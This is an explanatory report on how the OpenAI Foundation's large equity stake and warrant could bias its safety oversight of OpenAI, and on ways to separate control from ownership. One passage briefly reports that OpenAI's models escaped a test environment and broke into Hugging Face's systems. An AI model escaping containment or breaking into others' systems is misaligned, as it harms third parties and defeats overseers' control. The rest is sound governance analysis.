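# Proposals to insulate AI-lab foundations from their equity stakes

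## What is the conflict, and how strong is it?

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of AI models it judges unsafe. The Foundation also owns a large part of the company's shares, which make up nearly all of its wealth. If it delays or halts a product, it may therefore shrink its own endowment and have less to spend on medical research and other causes. Proposals for insulation aim to stop the value of a foundation's shares from influencing how it oversees the company.

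### How one charity came to hold both

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. To pay for larger research it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and let in outside investors, with a cap on what they could earn. Profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose direct share of the business was small: about 2%, by press reports from 2023 that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites. (Not For Private Gain is an advocacy group whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and members of two AI policy organisations.)

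In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with charitable projects but no control over the business. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, OpenAI completed a different plan on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit kept control and was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. The plan removed the profit caps and gave the Foundation ordinary shares, amounting to 26% of the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, an early investor, received 27%, worth around $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

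Four things that the Foundation holds or runs matter for the conflict.

The OpenAI Foundation's equity stake consists of ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26% of the company at the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft and the employees own the same kind of shares, and their stakes rise and fall in value in the same proportion as the foundation's.

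The warrant entitles the foundation to shares on top of its 26% if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has described the extra shares as significant but has not published their number. In *An Eye on OpenAI*, a note for clients of the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) complained that investors cannot work out how far the warrant would dilute them.

Only the Foundation holds the company's Class N stock, which lets it appoint every member of the board and replace directors at any time. This power does not depend on how many ordinary shares the Foundation owns.

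The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board reviews how the company develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The conditions that the attorneys general attached to the restructuring require the committee's members to consider only the mission when they decide.

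### What the holdings are worth

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, and other outlets were reporting its figures by 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that on 31 December 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, about $167 billion in total. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year. The "rights" are almost certainly the warrant, because IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, lists the holdings as equity and warrants. The same report says the Foundation has passed Harvard University and the Gates Foundation to become the richest charity in the United States.

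Very little of this money could be spent immediately. Much of the fortune exists on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) notes, and no rule forces the Foundation to turn it into cash. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because US tax law classes it as a public charity, despite its name. Five per cent of $167 billion would have been over $8 billion, while the Foundation gave $41 million. Its giving has since increased. It approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the eight months to December 2026, IT之家 reported, and has paid out several hundred million.

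The year-end values are also out of date. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the equity stake at close to $200 billion in September. Deutscher (2026) later described a reported $11 billion funding round that valued all of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and the company's plan to list on a stock exchange in 2027.

At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. The Foundation's stake is almost certainly smaller than 26% by now, because the company issues new shares when it raises money, and it raised $122 billion in March 2026. Rolfes puts the company's valuation after that round at $852 billion. If all the new money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%. That would have been worth about $190 billion at the time, which fits the September figure, and would be worth about $275 billion at the November valuation. This is an estimate, and a huge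 block of shares might not sell at the price a few private investors agreed to pay.

### What a safety halt would cost the Foundation

If the SSC halted a release and the share price fell by 5%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $7 billion in value, based on the year-end figures. That is roughly 170 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

Now suppose the foundation had earlier sold four-fifths of its shares and spread the proceeds over other investments. It would have about $28 billion left in OpenAI, and the same halt would cost it about $1.4 billion, or 34 times its 2025 grants. The loss would be slightly larger if the proceeds went into a broad American index fund, because such funds own Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI. The sale would make the foundation's financial incentive to avoid a halt one-fifth as large, but wouldn't remove it.

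The multiple of 170 is so high largely because the 2025 grants were small. A $7 billion loss is at most seven years' worth of the recent $1 billion commitments, and a little over a quarter of the $25 billion that the Foundation has promised for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. The loss looks smaller by these comparisons, but a board that had to explain losing a quarter of its flagship programme would still be under pressure. The loss also grows with the company's value. At the November price, 5% is nearer $14 billion.

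The 5% figure is an assumption, because OpenAI has no public share price that would show how investors reacted to an earlier delay. A listing in 2027 would change that uncomfortably, since the share price would show the cost of a halt within minutes of the announcement.

Halting a model can serve both safety and the foundation's finances. If the model would have caused a disaster for which courts, regulators or customers punished OpenAI, halting it also protects the share price, and a director who cared only about the endowment would vote the same way as one who cared only about the mission. The conflict arises in the cases for which one would want a safety committee, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, or where the danger is real but too uncertain or too distant for investors to have priced it in.

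There is some evidence that the SSC will act despite the money. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this testimony encouraging but could not learn when the delays happened or why. Any delay before October 2025 came before the Foundation had a 26% stake to lose. A delay of days or weeks, if that is what these were, also tests the incentive much less than an open-ended halt to a flagship product.

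A lack of information can also weaken oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the SSC knew about the warning signs in the preceding weeks. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. If nobody tells them about a danger, they cannot weigh it against $7 billion, and no form of financial insulation will help.

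### What the warrant adds

Each dollar increase in the share price adds the same amount to the value of the ordinary shares, but the warrant pays nothing until the price exceeds ten times its starting level.

A share price that rises tenfold in 15 years grows by 10^(1/15) − 1, or about 16.6%, a year. If the price is flat for one year, it must grow by an average of about 17.9% a year over the other 14 to reach the same level. If it is flat for two years, the required rate is 19.4%. A long pause for safety could easily cause a flat year, and the Foundation would then need faster growth to collect on its warrant. One flat month raises the required rate only from 16.6% to 16.7%, so the warrant should have little influence on a decision to hold back one model for a few weeks. It matters much more for large decisions, such as whether to stop training frontier models for a year, or whether to honour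 the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that is close to building AGI.

The warrant also makes risk more attractive. For example, one strategy might be certain to raise the share price fivefold, while another has an even chance of raising it tenfold, or slightly more, and an even chance of reducing it to zero. Ignoring dilution, the original $130 billion stake would become $650 billion under the safe strategy. Under the risky one it would become either $1.3 trillion or zero, which also averages $650 billion. A charity would normally choose the safe strategy, since its first $650 billion would surely do more good than its second, but only the risky strategy can trigger the warrant.

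The problem remains even if OpenAI does extremely well. OpenAI says the number of shares the Foundation receives from its warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, and increases the further that price exceeds the set level. An option settled in shares would work this way. If it covers N shares and the final price is S times the starting price, the Foundation receives N × (1 − 10/S) shares for any S above 10. That is none at tenfold, a sixth of the N shares at twelvefold, and half of them at twentyfold. A certain tenfold rise would therefore earn the Foundation nothing from the warrant, while an even chance of a twentyfold rise or a fall to zero might earn it a great deal.

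How much more the gamble is worth depends on N, the undisclosed number of shares the warrant covers. On average, the gamble on a twentyfold rise is worth 50% more than the certain tenfold rise if the warrant covers as many shares as the Foundation already owns, and 5% more if it covers a tenth as many.

The tax filing allows a rough estimate. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, requires an interest rate, here 4.5%, and the share price's annual volatility, which might be anywhere from 40% to 80% for a company like OpenAI. If $26.8 billion was a fair value for the warrant at the end of 2025, these inputs imply that it covers between a quarter and nine-tenths as many shares as the Foundation owns. The gamble would then be worth 13% to 45% more than the certain outcome. The warrant's actual terms could change these figures a lot, but they would have to be unusual to make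 the effect trivial.

Under the same formula, doubling the share price's annual volatility from 40% to 80%, with the current price unchanged, makes the warrant about three and a half times as valuable. A wider spread of possible outcomes for OpenAI therefore raises the warrant's value even if the company is not expected to do better on average.

The warrant also increases the loss from an ordinary setback. When a share price falls, an option loses a larger percentage of its value than the underlying share does. On the same assumptions, the 5% fall that takes $7 billion off the equity stake would take another $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion off the warrant.

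All this seems less remote now than it might have in late 2025. By the rough estimate above, OpenAI's share price slightly more than doubled between the restructuring and November 2026. Reaching the tenfold mark from there would require growth of only about 12% a year.

### Whose conflict is it?

One of the two kinds of conflict of interest here is personal, meaning that it arises from an individual director's investments, job or other duties. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and also sits on the board of the Foundation, the charity that oversees the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain warned that this too may create conflicts. Most of the other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board and owe duties to both organizations.

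An institutional conflict belongs to the organisation. If every director of the Foundation were replaced by someone who owned no technology shares, had never met Altman and did no business with OpenAI, the $7 billion loss would be just as large, and it would still fall on the charity whose interests the new directors had sworn to protect. Selling all the Foundation's shares would not remove Altman's personal conflict either, because he would still be chief executive of the company he helps to oversee.

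A director with a personal conflict can recuse themselves and let the others vote. Recusal can't resolve a conflict that belongs to the whole institution, because every director shares it.

The attorneys general have not fully resolved the institutional conflict, even though the SSC must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation is a shareholder, so on a plain reading its own losses should not count. But the Foundation's money is for the mission. A conscientious director could reason that $7 billion less for the charity means $7 billion less for curing diseases, that curing diseases is part of how AGI is to benefit humanity, and that the loss should therefore count. The director would be considering the same loss the rule excludes, but as a harm to the charity's beneficiaries, and could do so without greed or disloyalty to the charity. A legal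 duty can forbid this reasoning, but it is hard to detect, especially when the evidence about a model is ambiguous and there is a decent argument for release.

The shares can also influence the Foundation's choice of company directors and its grants, as well as the SSC. Not For Private Gain gave the example of research that might expose risks in OpenAI's models. The Foundation says it wants to fund work on AI risk, but such findings could cost the company money. The group also worried that the Foundation might favour ChatGPT training for people who might lose their jobs.

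### The case for keeping the stake

OpenAI defends the link between the charity's wealth and the company's success. On the day of the restructuring, board chair Bret Taylor argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the better the company does, the more the equity stake is worth, and that the Foundation will spend that value on philanthropy. In his view, the business and the charity serve the same mission, one by building AI and the other by giving money away. He added that the new arrangement gives the charity "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". OpenAI had made much the same argument when it announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

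The argument about timing is stronger than critics tend to allow. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had a claim on profits above the investors' caps, which might have been enormous one day but was worth nothing until then. The nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg figure that The Chronicle of Philanthropy repeated. A charity that wants to prepare the world for powerful AI needs its money early. Even Not For Private Gain, which describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts the large equity stake as a benefit.

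Taylor's argument supports the charity having the value, but it does less to show that the charity should keep that value in OpenAI shares. If the Foundation sold shares at a fair price, it would be just as rich and could fund the same research. It would give up only the amount by which OpenAI's growth exceeded that of whatever it bought instead. That could be a very large sum, and anyone who proposes a sale has to address it, but the argument for holding the shares then depends on a forecast about one company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofit organisations, planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case an AI bubble bursts. The risk of losing the money would be a reason to sell even if the Foundation had no say over the company.

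The disagreement over the warrant is sharper. Some critics thought the charity had received too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the company, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* presents the warrant as OpenAI's answer to such complaints. Not For Private Gain shared the concern about value but objected to the form. The group wrote that a trigger of ten times in 15 years gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed where caution might serve the public better, and that this might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The two complaints conflict because every extra share that makes the deal fairer to the charity also gives it more to lose from a halt, unless someone changes what the charity is allowed to hold or who decides about it.

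A defender of the warrant could fairly argue that its 15-year horizon should encourage care about dangers that would hurt OpenAI, since a company that grows recklessly for two years and ruins itself in the third pays the Foundation nothing. This argument doesn't apply to dangers that would not hurt OpenAI, or to the preference for wide swings, which comes from the tenfold threshold and would exist whatever the horizon. For single releases, the warrant creates less of a conflict than the critics suggest, because a few weeks' delay barely changes its value and most of the pressure comes from the ordinary shares. The critics have the stronger case on a pause of a year or more.

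### Five ways to loosen the link

A compulsory sale timetable would require the Foundation to reduce its holding to set levels by fixed dates. An independent investment committee would take decisions about the shares away from the people who oversee the company. Separating votes from economic interest would let the Foundation keep its power over the company's board while reducing or giving up its financial exposure. Recusal rules would require directors with a personal conflict to stay out of decisions the conflict affects. Conditions set by attorneys general would turn any of these promises into an obligation that a state official can enforce.

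## Can a foundation keep control of a company without owning its shares?

OpenAI's legal documents already separate control of the company from ownership of its ordinary shares. If the OpenAI Foundation sold every ordinary share it owns, it would keep its Class N stock and still choose the company's directors. But the sale would make it easier for other investors to remove directors whom the Foundation wanted to keep.

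### What the Class N stock controls

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the state's conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. It also describes the Class N rights, partly by quoting the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI Group PBC filed in Delaware when it was formed.

The Foundation's most important right is to appoint the company's directors, which no other investor can do, however large its stake. The Foundation can also remove directors, but it shares that power with the other shareholders.

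In addition, the company needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states its mission;
- sell its material assets as a whole, or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in venture-capital contracts usually means a merger or other change of control;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for Class B stock;
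- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that would hurt the Class N holder disproportionately.

The exception for Class B stock is puzzling. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, took it to mean that the company may issue Class B shares so long as they cannot vote. But the wording suggests that Class B shares can elect directors in some circumstances, because a rule about shares that elect directors would need no exception for shares that never do. Perhaps Class B shares carry that right only if the Class N stock ceases to exist, which would fit the Foundation's "sole" power of appointment. If they carry it sooner, the exception is a gap in the Foundation's control.

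The Class N stock may be a single share. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares, and the one share above 17,870,000,000 is probably the Foundation's.

The Foundation has no listed right to approve budgets, products or new issues of ordinary shares, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which reported evidence from Elon Musk's expert witness in his lawsuit, firing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas it previously took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The Foundation could still remove the chief executive by replacing directors until two-thirds agreed, but that is slower and much more conspicuous than a single vote.

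The power to appoint directors also matters less if those directors must balance the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that the directors of a public benefit corporation would not owe their primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the corporation's certificate required it. The certificate now requires this, but only on safety and security issues. On lobbying or pricing, the Foundation's appointees may consider shareholders' returns.

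The power to halt a release rests with the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The MOU requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC an effective right of approval over safety decisions. Neither the committee nor, as the MOU describes it, the contract depends on how many shares the Foundation owns.

### Selling the shares and keeping the control

The MOU says the Foundation keeps control "so long as" it holds Class N stock, and it sets no minimum holding of ordinary shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) conclude from this, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the Foundation can sell its equity stake at any time and still control the board.

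Aguilar and Bracy meant this as a warning to people who might buy OpenAI shares when the company lists on a stock exchange. Both belong to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share offerings, asking it to make OpenAI disclose every governance risk and what each might cost investors. In the article, they argued that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had done so. They pointed out that the certificate does not define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has authority. A buyer therefore cannot tell how much of the business a charity with no shares might one day be able to stop.

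Most charities that control a company do so through their shares, so they must choose between diversifying and keeping control. The OpenAI Foundation's control does not depend on its equity stake, so it could diversify to insulate itself from that stake without giving up control.

OpenAI's IPO filing should settle some of the open questions about Class N stock, but *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reported in June 2026 that the company had submitted its draft confidentially. US rules require OpenAI to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. In September, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and that OpenAI had not amended the certificate since the restructuring. The group asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive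 the listing.

The MOU also lets the Foundation's own board give the control away, and Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Sam Altman wanted it to. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a material reduction in the Class N rights. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar promise of advance notice to Delaware's attorney general. Notice gives the states time to go to court but no power to veto the decision themselves.

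### What a sale would weaken

Both the Foundation and the company's shareholders can remove directors. Not For Private Gain, citing the certificate, explains that shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's ordinary shares make a two-thirds vote harder to win.

Suppose that every ordinary share carries one vote, that Class N stock adds none, and that the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, whether or not their owners vote. If the Foundation owns a fraction *f* of the shares and opposes the removal, owners of (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*) of the remaining shares must support it. That is about 90% if the Foundation still has its original 26%, and 67% if it has sold all its shares.

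Dilution has already lowered the barrier to removal. If the Foundation's stake has fallen to about 22%, as OpenAI's fundraising suggests, removal takes 85% of the other shares. If the stake is roughly 25%, as the June news report said, it would take 89%. The table shows how the barrier falls as the Foundation sells shares, and how much the Foundation would lose, excluding the warrant, from a 5% drop in the share price at OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion.

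| Foundation's holding | Other shares needed to remove a director | Foundation's loss from a 5% price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | $16 billion |
| 22% | 85% | $14 billion |
| 10% | 74% | $6 billion |
| 5% | 70% | $3 billion |
| 0% | 67% | None |

Cutting the Foundation's stake from 22% to 5% would reduce its exposure by more than three-quarters and lower the barrier by 15 percentage points, to 70%. That seems a good trade, particularly because 70% is still a lot of shares to assemble against the board of a large listed company.

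How OpenAI counts the threshold for removal could matter more than the sale, because many small investors never vote. Suppose the Foundation has sold its entire stake and the owners of 70% of the shares vote. If the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, as is common in American company charters, removal needs 95% of the votes cast. That falls to 67% if only the votes cast are counted. Preferred stock could also change these figures, since the certificate authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to Donovan, and those might carry votes.

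Large shareholders make the barrier less reliable than it looks from the percentages. At the restructuring, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and everyone other than Microsoft and the Foundation owned 47%. With the Foundation opposed, nobody could reach two-thirds without Microsoft, and Microsoft needed support from the owners of 84% of those other shares. If the Foundation had sold its 26% to a wide range of investors, Microsoft would have needed only 54% of the shares it did not own. A Foundation that sells should therefore care who buys, because a few large holders can agree on a removal much faster than many small ones.

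OpenAI names seven people who sat on the company's board after the restructuring, and two more joined in July 2026. If all nine are still there, investors could use this power to remove three directors every 12 months. Only the Foundation could appoint replacements, and it could choose people with the same views as those removed.

Shareholders also have no vote over the Foundation's board or the SSC. If the committee halted a model and shareholders responded by removing three company directors, the halt would stand. But the threat of removal would have an earlier and less visible effect. A director who enjoys the position may speak up less for caution if angry investors can remove them, and a candidate with a reputation to protect may decline the job.

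The Foundation could try to close this gap before selling. Under Delaware law, normally only the class of shares that elected a director can remove that director without cause, so the extra power for other shareholders was probably a concession to investors. OpenAI could limit that power to cases of misconduct or remove it entirely. Investors would want something in return, and the best time to bargain is before the listing, when companies usually rewrite their certificates anyway. The change would be harder afterwards because American stock exchanges generally forbid listed companies from selectively reducing the voting rights of existing public shareholders.

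### How other companies separate votes from money

Robert Bosch GmbH, the German engineering company, has separated its voting rights from its profits since the 1960s. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the equity but has no votes, and its dividends pay for its charitable work. A trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, has about 93% of the votes and almost no equity, and acts as the company's owner. The founder's family has most of the remaining votes.

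A Bosch-style plan for OpenAI would be the reverse of a sale. The Foundation would keep its wealth in OpenAI shares and give its Class N stock to a separate trust. The trustees could then support a halt without losing money, and the Foundation would still profit if the company grew. But the Foundation would remain just as exposed to the share price, which would give it a strong reason to lobby the trustees. Someone would also have to choose the trustees. Bosch's trust draws on senior business people, including the company's own leaders. That suits its purpose of keeping an industrial firm independent and well run, but it would be a poor model for deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system.

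The plan would also undo much of what the attorneys general obtained. They left the SSC and the power to appoint the board with the Foundation, whose directors are bound by charity law. A new trust would need equivalent duties and a new contract for the SSC. Otherwise, the halt power would stay with the charity that still owned the shares.

Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, adopted a similar split in 2022. According to Mowshowitz, the Patagonia Purpose Trust holds 2% of the shares and all the votes, while the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit, holds 98% of the shares and receives the profits. He adds that the founder's family, the Chouinards, controls the company. Legal separation does not guarantee that different people make the decisions, as OpenAI's overlapping boards also show.

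Mowshowitz brought up Patagonia because an OpenAI employee had joked that OpenAI now had the same greedy structure. The comparison fails because the companies differ in who gets the profit. All of Patagonia's profit goes to charitable causes, and a charity owns nearly all of Bosch's equity, so hardly any outside investor loses money when the voting trust gives up some profit for a principle. Investors other than the Foundation already own about three-quarters of OpenAI, and they would own all of it after a full sale. A charity with no shares would then decide how much of other people's profit to give up, an arrangement that neither Patagonia nor Bosch has tested.

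A "golden share" is a much narrower tool, with a veto over a few specified decisions and little or no claim on profits. Governments used golden shares to block foreign takeovers of companies they had privatised. Some firms now use them for steward-ownership, a model in which the people running a business hold the votes but cannot sell the company for their own gain. An outside foundation typically holds a share with about 1% of the votes and can veto a sale of the company or any change to the steward-ownership rules. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, has given such a share to the Purpose Foundation.

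The Foundation's list of approval rights works much like a golden share. With those rights alone, the Foundation could protect the company's mission statement and block a hostile merger. But it could not replace a reckless board, and a mission statement rarely stops a product launch. If OpenAI's investors offered to let the Foundation keep its vetoes in return for giving up its power to appoint directors, that would be a bad deal for the Foundation.

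Mirrored voting is a way to neutralise the votes attached to shares that an owner keeps. The owner, or a trustee, votes them in the same proportion as everyone else's. If 60% of the other votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of the mirrored ones. American investment law uses this rule for some funds that own shares in other funds, to stop the buyer from dominating the fund it has bought. (Some health insurers that converted from nonprofits used voting trusts, in which a trustee votes the charity's shares under fixed rules.)

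Mirrored voting, in which the Foundation would vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders, would be worse for OpenAI than doing nothing. It suits an owner whose voting power is the problem, but the Foundation's problem is its financial interest. If the Foundation mirrored the vote on removing a director, a proposal backed by 67% of the other shares would pass, as it would if the Foundation had sold its shares. The Foundation would lose the protection its shares give to directors and keep all of its financial exposure.

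Anthropic has gone furthest in giving power to people with no financial stake. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they have no endowment to protect when they pick a board. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, however, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's Class N stock is better protected on paper, since nobody can weaken it without the Foundation's agreement. Unlike the Foundation, the trust has no committee like the SSC with a contractual right to halt a release. Its formal power is over the choice of directors.

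### Is power without a stake accountable?

Company law usually gives votes to shareholders because they gain or lose depending on how well the company is run. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the classic version of this argument in 1983, arguing that people whose share of the votes exceeds their share of the gains and losses will not have the right incentives when they vote.

OpenAI's case gives some support to the argument that a committee may raise too many false alarms if it loses no money from them. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a halt that knocked 5% off the share price would cost shareholders about $62 billion. The Foundation would bear about $14 billion of that with a 22% stake, but nothing if it held no shares, even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

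The Foundation may also raise too few objections when objecting would lose it money, and that danger is the reason for insulation. The SSC is known to have caused only a few delays, and neither those nor the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that it is too eager to stop things. A small remaining stake, perhaps 5%, would make the Foundation share in the cost of a mistaken halt. But $3 billion is a lot of money to a charity and very little beside the other shareholders' $59 billion, so the stake would do little to align the Foundation's interests with theirs.

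In 2006 the law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black named the most worrying kind of mismatch "empty voting", in which someone holds votes without the matching economic interest. In their best-known example, the drug company Mylan agreed in 2004 to buy another, King Pharmaceuticals. The hedge fund Perry Capital owned King shares and would profit if the deal went through. It bought nearly 10% of Mylan to vote for the purchase, and used other trades to cancel out any loss if Mylan's share price fell. Perry would therefore profit from the deal even if Mylan paid far too much.

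A Foundation that had sold its shares would literally be an empty voter, but Perry's position was alarming for two reasons that do not apply here. Perry stood to gain from a decision that could hurt the company whose shares it was voting, and the other shareholders could not easily see this. The Foundation's position would be public, and it would have at most a small bet against OpenAI. If it put the proceeds into a broad index fund, it would own shares in Alphabet and other rivals, which could benefit from a halt at OpenAI. It could avoid this by leaving AI companies out of the portfolio.

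The research on companies with unequal voting rights is less reassuring. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in 2010 that American companies with two classes of shares tended to be worth less when insiders had more votes, and worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have since argued that a controller's incentives get worse as its economic stake shrinks. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, can keep half the votes with about 9% of the equity, whereas the Foundation could control all board appointments with no equity.

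Founders with small stakes do damage mainly by enriching themselves, for instance through generous pay or deals with their other businesses, and by staying on too long. Charity law forbids the Foundation's directors to take its assets for themselves, but it does much less to stop them from staying on too long, because the board chooses its own members and no shareholder can vote them out. The special rights could also entrench the board. Fortune (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special votes for the nonprofit board after Elon Musk and other investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The votes could help the board to fend off hostile bids and overrule other investors. Not For Private Gain noted that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their special powers would chiefly strengthen them against large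 shareholders such as Microsoft.

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* (September 2025) made this complaint most forcefully. OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit both special control and what was likely to be the largest shareholding. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the result a "double level of unaccountability" because the company would answer to almost nobody but the nonprofit, which the company ran in practice. The group wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit or, failing that, to send the money to a separate charity.

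Selling the ordinary shares would address half of this complaint. Outside investors would then own the whole company and could remove up to a third of its directors in a year. This extra removal power looks like a weakness from the Foundation's side, but for Public Citizen's purposes it is a modest check on a board that only the Foundation can elect.

Another question is who oversees the people who protect the mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit investors must give up. They know of only one earlier example, the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, and conclude that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

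When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who continued selling in the settlements. The independent board sued but failed to reverse the sale.

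Fried and Reiter blame the guardians for the failure at Ben & Jerry's. One could equally blame the guardians' lack of power, since Unilever appointed the chief executive and could sell part of the business over the board's objections. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole company board and must approve any sale of the company's material assets as a whole. It would be much harder to get around, so more would depend on whether its judgement is good. One failure at an ice-cream company is little evidence of how often such judgement is good.

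The best answer to all these critics is that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the charity, its mission and the public who should benefit, not to investors. A state attorney general can take them to court for breaching those duties. Not For Private Gain argues that the duties also cover how the Foundation uses its Class N stock, so an attorney general could intervene if it appointed directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. Shareholder votes cannot replace this oversight, because shareholders have no reason to punish a board for releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

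This check is much weaker in practice than in theory. An attorney general has thousands of charities to supervise and little expertise in AI, and usually hears of a bad decision only after the Foundation has made it. The people whom a halt would protect cannot vote and generally cannot sue to enforce the mission. California does seem to be paying attention. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that the attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. But if the Foundation gave up its shares and its directors kept deferring to the company, they would still not be inclined to object, even with no investments to protect.

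## Has the law ever made a charity sell its founding company's shares?

American law has forced charities to sell shares in the companies they came from. Congress did it with a tax rule in 1969, and state officials did it in the 1990s and 2000s when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. In both cases the main aim was to end the charity's control of the business. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to keep control, so these precedents offer less direct support for a sale. State law also tells charities to diversify their investments, and that duty probably covers the Foundation's ordinary shares, but a board has a lot of room to justify keeping them.

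### The abuses behind the 1969 rule

During the Depression, Congress raised the tax on the largest American estates to 70%. Henry Ford feared that his heirs would have to sell the Ford Motor Company to pay it. *Control Stock* (Abrahamson, 2020) describes his attorney's solution. The Fords created the Ford Foundation in 1936 and left it 95% of the company's shares, all of them non-voting. The family kept the other 5%, which carried all the votes, and saved an estimated $321 million in inheritance tax.

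Hundreds of business owners copied Ford over the next three decades, and the public often got little in return. No law required foundations to give anything away, and owners who wanted to reinvest their profits had little reason to pay dividends to a charity. The Ford Foundation gave away only about $1 million a year until Ford died in 1947. As late as 1968, the Houston Endowment gave away 14.4% of its income.

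Wright Patman, a congressman from Texas, campaigned against these arrangements in the 1960s. The Treasury investigated and proposed that no foundation should own more than 20% of a company's votes or 20% of the value of its equity, according to HistPhil (2020), a blog about the history of philanthropy. Congress kept the limit on votes but dropped the separate limit on value for future holdings. The Senate Finance Committee reasoned in its 1969 report that non-voting shares were unlikely to preserve a family's control if the family itself had few votes.

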